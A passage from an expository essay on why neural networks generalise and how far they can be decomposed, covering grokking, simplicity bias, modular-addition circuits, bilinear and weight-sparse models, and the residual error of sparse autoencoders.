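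Some networks memorise their training data first and generalise much later, which researchers call grokking. The usual example is modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 96 and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained a small network on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. It got all the training pairs right within the first few passes through the data, but needed about 1,000 passes to get the others right.

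Memorising the training pairs means storing about 4,700 answers of 6.6 bits each, roughly 31,000 bits in all, whereas the rule fits in one sentence. So we would expect complexity to fall when the network switches from memorising to using the rule, and it did. The weights stayed complex while the network could only reproduce its training examples, became simpler once its error on the other pairs had reached zero, and kept getting simpler after that. This order makes it hard to say that simplification caused the generalisation. Training may just have removed what was left of the memorised answers once they were no longer needed.

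*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) describes a measure of complexity based on lossy compression, which discards detail that makes little difference to the result. By this measure, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the network found a pattern that generalised. Complexity started low because an untrained network has hardly any performance to preserve. Networks trained without regularisation (weight decay and similar penalties) stayed complex and never generalised. In both studies, networks were more complex when they memorised. Researchers who analysed the inner workings of networks that had grokked modular addition found a readable algorithm.

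### Random weights often give simple functions

How a network handles new inputs depends on the function it computes, and simpler weights don't guarantee a simpler function. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so we can write each function as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They estimated a list's complexity with a compression method related to the one in gzip.

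Researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. A function's probability roughly halved with every extra bit of complexity. Random programs tend to produce simple patterns in much the same way.

The number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity, which counteracts this bias. In Mingard and colleagues' standard network, the two effects almost cancelled, so random weights were about equally likely to give a function of any complexity. With a slightly weaker bias, random weights would favour complex functions. For example, if each extra bit divided a function's probability by 2⁰·⁹ instead of 2, functions that were 100 bits more complex would come up, as a group, about 1,000 times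 as often.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing on the other inputs. The standard network did much better than guessing when the target function was simple, but badly when the target was very complex.

### Making a network chaotic

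Other researchers had found that networks favour simple functions. It was harder to show that this preference is why they generalise, because nobody had a good way to weaken it and see what happened. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using tanh as the activation function and increasing the spread of the initial weights, adjusted for layer width, from 1 to 8.

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole and colleagues had worked out the effect of this change. When a network receives two nearly identical inputs, the weights in each layer multiply the difference between them, and tanh, whose curve flattens at both ends, reduces it. The difference shrinks from layer to layer if the weights are small (the ordered regime) and grows if they are large (the chaotic regime). With a spread of 8, a very wide network roughly doubles a small difference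 at each layer, so ten layers can multiply it by over 1,000. Nearby inputs can then end up with unrelated outputs, and a function that behaves like this everywhere is unlikely to have a short description.

The chaotic network was still biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produced the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the enormous number of complex ones. After training, both kinds of network fitted the 64 examples perfectly. The standard network usually arrived at a function simpler than the target, and the chaotic network at a more complex one. The chaotic network also made far more mistakes on new inputs when the target was simple. Both did badly on very complex targets.

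Networks generalised worse when Mingard and colleagues made them more sensitive. This is a problem for Havlík, who thinks that extreme sensitivity allows networks to acquire their capabilities. His main example was a small change to a weight, not to an input. But he also says that non-linearity amplifies small differences, and a chaotic network does this more than an ordered one.

Mingard and colleagues predicted much of this without training any networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random weights give a function that complex by the chance that the best such functions fit all the examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions were close to what the trained networks did. This suggests that gradient descent finds roughly the functions we would find by trying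 random weights until some fitted, if we could wait long enough.

Wolfram might welcome this result, since he thinks training picks out whatever happens to fit, but simple functions are heavily overrepresented among the functions it can pick from.

The pattern was similar for handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks that were deeper in the chaotic regime, because they had larger starting weights or more layers, made more errors on new pictures. These networks are small, and the experiments address why networks generalise at all, not why some do it better than others. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces. A complicated mechanism can also compute a function with a short description, so a bias towards simple functions doesn't mean we will be able to understand how the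 network works.

### Labels with no pattern

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, so that one cat might be labelled "truck" and the next "frog". The networks learned the labels almost perfectly. This disproved an older explanation of generalisation, that networks can't represent functions that are too complex.

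A label picked at random from ten equally likely options carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 such labels contain about 166,000 incompressible bits. The networks could store all of these labels, but this didn't help them label new pictures, because there was no pattern to generalise.

Mingard and colleagues ran a milder version with 1,000 handwritten digits, scrambling a quarter or half of the labels. Their networks still matched every training label, including the scrambled ones. As the target became more complex, the networks with a stronger bias towards simplicity lost some of their advantage. So the bias doesn't stop a network from learning a very complex function when nothing simpler fits the data, but in the random-label experiment the network gained no capability by doing so.

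### Simple features first

Ordinary training also makes the function more complex in some ways. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) followed 10,000 features of one image network through training. They counted a feature as simple if a linear function could read it from the early layers, and as complex if a linear function could read it only from the late layers. Features for grass and sky were simple, while those for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

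Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones appeared gradually. But the complex features tended to matter less to the network's decisions, and the most important features became readable at earlier layers as training went on. The network was adding features that took many steps to compute while finding shorter ways to compute the ones it relied on most. The University of Göttingen's press release *Looking deep into the Network* (2023) reports a related trend in a network that recognised handwritten digits, where fewer neurons were involved in coding the information as training progressed.

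Fel and colleagues studied a single network, and they measured a feature's complexity by the number of layers needed to compute it rather than by the length of its description. A feature can take many layers to compute and still have a short description, such as the tent map applied ten times in a row.

### Facts that no rule can replace

Much of what a language model has to learn is incompressible. For example, no rule predicts a stranger's phone number. A random seven-digit number contains about 23 bits, and a model can reproduce it only if its weights store those bits.

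Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up facts and estimated that they can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a phone number takes up about 12 weights. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data and estimated about 3.6 bits per weight. The two figures measure slightly different things. Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge of separate facts, while Morris and colleagues counted how many bits a model saves when used to compress the data. Both figures are far below the 16 or 32 bits a weight usually takes up, which fits with how well image models work after their weights are rounded.

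Here incompressibility does contribute to what a network can do. A model that answers questions about millions of people has to store a lot of incompressible information, more than a much smaller model could hold. Answering these questions also counts as a capability, because people can phrase them in ways the model has never seen.

But the facts are incompressible in the way a phone book is. The entries are separate, and one lookup method works for all of them. A store of facts can therefore be incompressible and still be decomposable. Its size explains how many questions a model can answer, but not how the model finds the answers. Morris and colleagues also found that once models had too much data to memorise, they began to generalise and memorised particular examples less.

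### Does more complex data make better models?

Complexity in the training data might also help. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models to predict cellular automata, each model on a single rule. They then froze the models' inner weights and trained only new input and output layers for three other tasks. Two were puzzles, one easy and one hard, about shapes that change colour, turn or move according to a pattern. The third was to predict the next move in games between strong chess players.

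Models trained on rules that produced more complex patterns tended to learn the puzzles in fewer passes and to predict more chess moves correctly. Those trained on rules that combine order with complicated behaviour did best on chess, and those trained on some chaotic rules did worse on the harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, and conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity".

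The details don't support the idea that irreducibility helps. The chaotic rules that gave poor results include the parity rule, 150, and its opposite, rule 105. Both have shortcuts, even though Zhang and colleagues suggest that rules in this group may be too random to predict. Models also did better on the later tasks if they had learned to predict only the next step instead of five steps ahead, although predicting the next step takes only an eight-row table.

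The benefit may simply come from variety. Under many of the simple rules, the pattern soon dies out or repeats, so the model trains on nearly the same data over and over. The more complex rules keep producing new combinations of cells.

Zhang and colleagues have another explanation. They think models trained on complex rules learned a needlessly complicated solution, and that parts of it were useful for other tasks. These models gave more attention to earlier states (the correlation with complexity was 0.66), although the latest state is enough to predict the next one. Their explanation is possible, but the correlation doesn't show whether the extra attention helped with the puzzles or with chess.

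### What an observer with limited time can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that could explain a sweet spot. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for coin tosses, although there is nothing to learn from them. They therefore divide the information in data into two parts. From all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed computing time, they choose the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to record the data using its probabilities. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that someone with that much computing time could learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable.

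A record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because the best program for it is short and gives heads and tails equal probability. An alternating sequence of zeros and ones also has very little, because its program is short. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure cryptographic generator is like coin tosses to any observer without enough time to break the generator, even though the output's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Data with high epiplexity must contain many regularities that save more bits than they take to describe.

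Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks, because nobody can search through all possible programs. The simplest version adds up how far the loss is above its final value at each point in training. For example, if the loss starts 3 bits per token above its final value and falls steadily to that value over a million tokens, the model has learned about 1.5 million bits of structure. In their experiments with automata, rule 54, which produces travelling patterns, had the most structure to learn by this measure, and rule 30, which seems to have no shortcut, had hardly any.

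There isn't much theory behind the measure yet. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some kinds of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. This lower bound rises by only a fixed number of bits each time the amount of data doubles, and natural data seem to contain far more structure than that. They also point out that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

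They use AlphaZero as an example of why computing time matters. It learned to play its games from the rules, without human data. The rules and the training program are short, and together with the random seed they completely describe the trained network, so its weights have low Kolmogorov complexity however many there are. But getting the weights from that description requires repeating the whole training process. The same is true of a language model, except that the description must also include its training text.

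## How far have trained networks been taken apart?

AlphaZero's short description doesn't explain how its network chooses a move. To explain that, researchers have to identify parts of the trained network, work out what each part does and show that together they produce the behaviour. Where they succeed, the network can be decomposed, however non-linear it is.

### What counts as success

Plausible explanations of a network are easy to invent, so researchers test them by interfering with the network's parts. The usual method is ablation, replacing a part's activity with a constant, such as its average over many inputs, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Suppose researchers think twenty neurons are responsible for some behaviour. Those neurons are sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary if it disappears when only they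 are ablated.

Neither test is enough alone. A network might contain two copies of a mechanism, in which case each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. A part can also be necessary without performing the computation we want to explain, just as a radio needs its power cord even though the cord doesn't decode the signal.

A set of parts can also pass both tests before anyone knows how it works. Researchers who claim to understand it should be able to predict how altering a part in a particular way will change the output, or which unusual inputs will make the network fail.

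### Addition on a clock face

The best-known network that researchers have taken apart does modular addition, the usual example of grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. From its weights, they worked out that it places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds their angles.

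For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Seven numbers spaced evenly around a circle are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. Their angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 degrees past a full turn, the position of 2.

The network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the one with the highest score. On this circle the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For c = 2, the angle w(a + b − c) is one full turn, so the score is 1. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score about 0.62. With 113 numbers, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result.

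Several circles make the answer much clearer. On a second circle, each number is two steps of 51.4 degrees after the previous one, and on a third it is three steps. The number of steps is the circle's frequency. Wrong answers that score well on one circle do badly on another:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
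| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### Where the non-linearity comes in

Adding angles sounds like a linear operation. But the network represents each number by its coordinates on the circle, which are a cosine and a sine, and combining those takes multiplication:

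cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A linear network can't compute these products, just as it can't compute exclusive-or. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention and ReLU layers compute them. For 433 of the 512 ReLU neurons, a formula containing such products at a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The final step, comparing a + b with each possible c, is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights.

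This explanation passes the ablation tests unusually well. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine, so the five frequencies correspond to ten patterns of activity in the ReLU layer. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten patterns, the loss fell by half. When they removed only these ten, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. They also replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum reduced the loss, so the other 5% wasn't helping.

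They then used the algorithm to study training, measuring at each stage how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did on its training examples without them. The algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, and most of it was in place by about 9,400. The loss on new pairs fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

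This counts against treating a sudden new ability as a sign of irreducibility. But it doesn't refute Havlík's claim that we have to train a network to find out what it will learn. Nanda and colleagues had to train their network fully before they knew which frequencies to follow, and they say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

### Looking at the numbers in the right order

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but for some time their method looked much messier. Researchers looked for a few important frequencies and found that the networks used nearly all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of analysis. The frequencies were defined for numbers arranged around a circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which suits addition but not multiplication.

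For multiplication modulo 7, we can instead list the numbers from 1 to 6 as successive powers of 3, in the order 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their places in the list, 3 and 4, to get 7. The list repeats after six places, so place 7 is the same as place 1, which holds 3. This is correct because 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered this way, the network's activity again breaks down into a few frequencies, and the network is doing addition on a clock face.

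The network was just as decomposable before anyone found the right order, so when researchers see no structure in a network, the reason may be the coordinates they chose. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, an image generator that takes pictures of numbers and draws their sum, uses the same trigonometric identities.

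### A second way to add

Some networks add correctly without using the clock method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it couldn't depend on the input, which removed the easiest way to multiply. These networks also put the numbers on circles, but then averaged the positions of the two inputs, which gives the point halfway between them.

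Modulo 7, the pairs that add up to 2 are 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. Their halfway points all lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle, some at 51.4 degrees and the others on the opposite side, at 231.4 degrees. Doubling either angle gives the position of 2. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle like cuts through a pizza. The network needs only absolute values, not multiplication, to find the right line, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

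The method works poorly for numbers that are almost opposite each other on the circle, such as 3 and 6, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. That midpoint is 0.22 from the centre, compared with 1 for the pair 1 + 1. So if a network works this way and we leave it only one circle, it should fail for pairs whose difference puts them on opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues left a network only one circle, its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences, as predicted. Overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The accuracy of the network that used the clock method didn't depend on the difference in this way.

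Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it between the clock and pizza methods. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. So Havlík is right that we can't tell from an ability which mechanism produces it. But once researchers looked inside the networks, they could explain both the clock and the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are the same algorithm at a more abstract level.

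### What the ReLU layer does

The feed-forward layers remained the hardest part to explain. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), interpretability researchers had historically treated them as "irreducible components" because of their non-linear activation functions. The word describes how researchers handled the layers, and nobody had proved that they couldn't be divided. Even in modular addition, Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the ReLU layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. By trying every input, Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the layer doubles the angle.

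Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed how this works in pizza networks. Suppose the halfway point is at angle θ. Each neuron receives cos(θ + φ), where φ is the neuron's own offset, and its ReLU sets negative values to zero. The neuron then adds its output to the score for answer c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ), where the offset is twice the one in the input.

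Adding up many such neurons approximates an area under a curve, in the way that people estimate areas by drawing thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle, and the exact area, over all offsets from −π to π, is

∫ ReLU[cos(θ + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(2θ − wc)

Since θ is w(a + b)/2, the right-hand side is two-thirds of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network needs.

Twelve neurons with offsets 30 degrees apart are enough to see this working. If a + b = 0, their contributions to an answer's score add up to 1.37 for the answer 0, to 0 for an answer a quarter of a turn away, and to −1.37 for an answer half a turn away. Without the ReLUs, the positive and negative contributions cancel and every answer scores 0. The result therefore depends entirely on the ReLU, which cuts off the negative half of each wave. This creates a component with twice the original frequency, and the output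 weights pick out that component.

In the trained network, the neurons' sum differed from the exact area by 3 to 5%. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every relevant neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions, and the remaining 24 fit less well.

Another discrepancy was that the network's total scores fit the clock method (98% of the variation explained) better than the pizza method (86%). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. This wave, which might have been mistaken for noise, strengthens the right answer for pairs that are nearly opposite each other, where the pizza method is weak.

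### Explanations that shorten a proof

Ablation tests can overrate an explanation, because an average over many inputs may hide rare failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test of whether an explanation makes it easier to prove how accurate a network is. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every possible input, without understanding how it works. A good explanation shortens the proof by covering many inputs at once. But the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so if the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guaranteed accuracy is low.

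They tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47. The table gives the average results for three kinds of proof.

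| Method of proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst about their order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because attention combines information in such a way that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it must also be right on the mixed input. So we can know quite accurately how well this network does without running it on every input.

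Shortening the proof further weakens its guarantees much more. Gross and colleagues replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations, each with only a small error. In the real network these errors mostly don't build up, but nobody could explain why, so the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. Some of the guarantees then fell to almost zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this lack of build-up.

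Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their ReLU layer. Without trying any inputs, they proved that the error in the area was at most 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. The true error is 3 to 5%, so the guarantee is real but very loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use such proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however it was found. So far, they have done this only for tiny networks.

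### Layers that only multiply

If ReLUs are hard to take apart, one could build networks without them. A bilinear layer has no activation function. It multiplies together two different weighted sums of its inputs, so its only non-linear operation is multiplying pairs of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this simple structure to break the layer down from its weights alone.

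For any output of the layer, we can write down a table of how strongly each pair of inputs affects it. A standard technique from linear algebra, eigendecomposition, turns that table into a list of patterns in the input. The output is then a sum with one term for each pattern: the layer measures how well the input matches the pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number. For example, the product of two inputs becomes

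x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

On the left, the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. On the right, we can work out each term separately and add the results. So the layer's output is a sum of what these patterns contribute, even though it isn't a sum of what its inputs contribute.

Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, and only a few of the 512 patterns for each class mattered. Keeping just a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The method would be of little use if every output needed hundreds of patterns. Two of the main patterns for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and two others detect the bottom part. Unlike the individual neurons in Wolfram's networks, the most important patterns were also very similar across training runs (0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical).

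Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a task from an interpretability contest. The network had to answer "true" for pictures that resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Another researcher had solved the original puzzle by combining several methods and using the data. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task, a single pattern contained the answer, but their method doesn't work on the original network, which was not bilinear.

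Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. In their language-model comparisons, bilinear layers did as well as layers with SwiGLU, a popular activation function, for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. They also report a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". However, the decomposition covers only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply products together, and a model with many layers contains far more complicated combinations.

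### Language models with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the weights instead of the activation function. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, so they hoped each neuron would have a recognisable function.

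They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it after they ablated the rest of the model. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss on the training text. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

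In the simplest example, the model closes a string of text in a program. The closing quotation mark has to match the opening one, single or double. The model does this in two steps, using a circuit with nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. Later, an attention head finds the token the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the string.

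A more complicated circuit determines whether a list in the program needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

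This is better evidence than a successful ablation, because the prediction came from the mechanism and covered inputs outside the original test. But Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. They are less sure about the circuit that tracks the type of a variable. They also say that in the more complex circuits, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also serve other functions, and that ablation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches what the model does.

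*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes a level lower, to single weights, and reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models. The tests covered Gao and colleagues' coding model, a model trained on simple stories, and dense models for comparison, including one with 70 million weights. Far fewer of the dense models' weights could be explained individually.

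### What the tangle is for

Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

Someone who thinks that irreducibility makes networks capable could argue that if untangling a network makes it hundreds of times less efficient, the tangle must be useful. That is probably true. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition might be fundamentally advantageous. They think part of the inefficiency is unavoidable, although some of it comes from training methods that leave many neurons permanently inactive and from computer chips that handle scattered zeros badly.

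However, the models compared had about the same loss. If a readable model and a tangled one predict text equally well, the tangle isn't necessary for that ability. It seems to reduce the compute needed to reach it. This matters a great deal in practice, since nobody can afford to train a readable version of a leading model, but it doesn't show that the ability comes from irreducibility. The comparison also covers only small models and easy tasks, and Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

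Researchers have begun to connect sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with extra layers that translate each model's activity into the other's. Then they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

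### Models that people actually use

Researchers have only partly explained large models. One approach is to trace how a model produces a single answer. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), whose work Gao and colleagues review, drew "attribution graphs" for models that companies offer to the public. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others between a particular prompt and the output. To make one, researchers first train transcoders, which are networks that imitate the feed-forward layers using a small number of active features at a time. This lets them express the influence of one feature on another as a linear contribution.

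Gao and colleagues credit this method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but they note that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do. They also report that the connections between features that should hold for every prompt are so noisy that researchers need a new graph for each prompt to get a clear picture. Each graph therefore explains one output, as Golden's matrices do, but not yet a capability. *Weight-based Decomposition* points out that transcoders replace the feed-forward layers, so they bypass the non-linear step instead of explaining it. An older method, which builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features, can need thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain one behaviour.

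In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the company's Claude models. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, they used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, to find which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The lens measures how a small change in the model's internal activity affects what it will eventually write, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activity patterns it picks out the "J-space". They argue that the model can report on these patterns and use them flexibly for deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing happens elsewhere.

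The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the J-space occupies a band of layers in the middle of the model. Their theory of consciousness inspired the study. Much of the public discussion has been about whether Claude is conscious, but that doesn't affect whether its computations can be taken apart. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

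The J-space usefully divides a large model into parts that researchers can identify by their function. But the lens only works forwards, from a pattern of activity to the words it leads to. A complete account would also have to explain how the earlier layers produced that pattern, and cover the much larger amount of processing that never enters the J-space.

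## Is the unexplained part of a network irreducible?

Even when researchers understand a network quite well, their explanation rarely covers everything it does. The rest may be unexplained only so far, as the multiplication networks were before someone listed the numbers in a better order. It may have an explanation that is extremely long. Or it may have no explanation simpler than the network itself. The rest would be irreducible in the sense that Wolfram's and Havlík's arguments require only in this last case.

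Each of these leaves some percentage of the network's activity or behaviour unexplained, so to tell them apart we have to see how that percentage changes when researchers use better tools or allow longer explanations.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The sum of a sparse autoencoder's features never quite matches the network's original activity. A longer list of features reduces this error, with diminishing returns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Doubling the list from 768 to 1,536 features cut the error by 18%, but the last doubling, to 98,304, cut it by only 6%. The error with the longest list was still 42% of the error with the shortest.

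In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of this error a linear map could predict from the network's original activity. Suppose the list has no feature for chess. Whenever the text is about chess, the error contains the pattern of activity that represents chess, and a linear map can read that pattern from the original activity. So if the error comes only from missing features, a linear map should be able to predict most of it.

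They tested this on three language models with 2 to 9 billion weights, fitting the maps to 150,000 recordings of activity and checking them on another 97,000. The maps predicted about half of the variation in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. Predicting only the size of the error was easier, with 70% to 95% of its variation predicted. Large autoencoders also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as small ones.

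Much of the error therefore seems likely to shrink with longer lists of features. But in the middle layers of two models, the part that no linear map could predict stayed about the same as the lists grew, provided that the number of features active at once didn't change. In other layers it seemed to shrink a little. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, it failed to explain 59% of the variation in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part. The features it found in the unpredictable part were also slightly harder to interpret. Putting the unpredictable part back still improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't irrelevant noise.

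This part is called "non-linear", but a non-linear error can be very simple. For example, suppose an autoencoder ignores every feature weaker than 0.5. A feature of strength 0.3 then causes an error of 0.3, while one of strength 0.8 causes none. The error is a non-linear function of the strength, but the cutoff explains it completely, and it comes from the autoencoder rather than the network.

This fault doesn't seem to be the main cause of the non-linear error. A better method of choosing which features to use reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the non-linear part. The non-linear part did shrink when autoencoders could use more features at once, so some of it may only need a longer explanation. In one layer, the outputs of autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the network also predicted 4 to 14% of the non-linear error. For most of this error, nobody yet knows whether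 a simpler account exists.

### Lists that change with their length

Another problem is that the features depend on how many the researcher asks for. Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

Researchers checked whether a list of features was complete by adding features from a longer list, one at a time. If a feature reduced the error, it carried information that the shorter list lacked. In the GPT-2 list of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the list of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the shorter list did noticeably worse on text containing that phrase.

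Longer lists also merge features into combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A list of nine can have a separate feature for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at once, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

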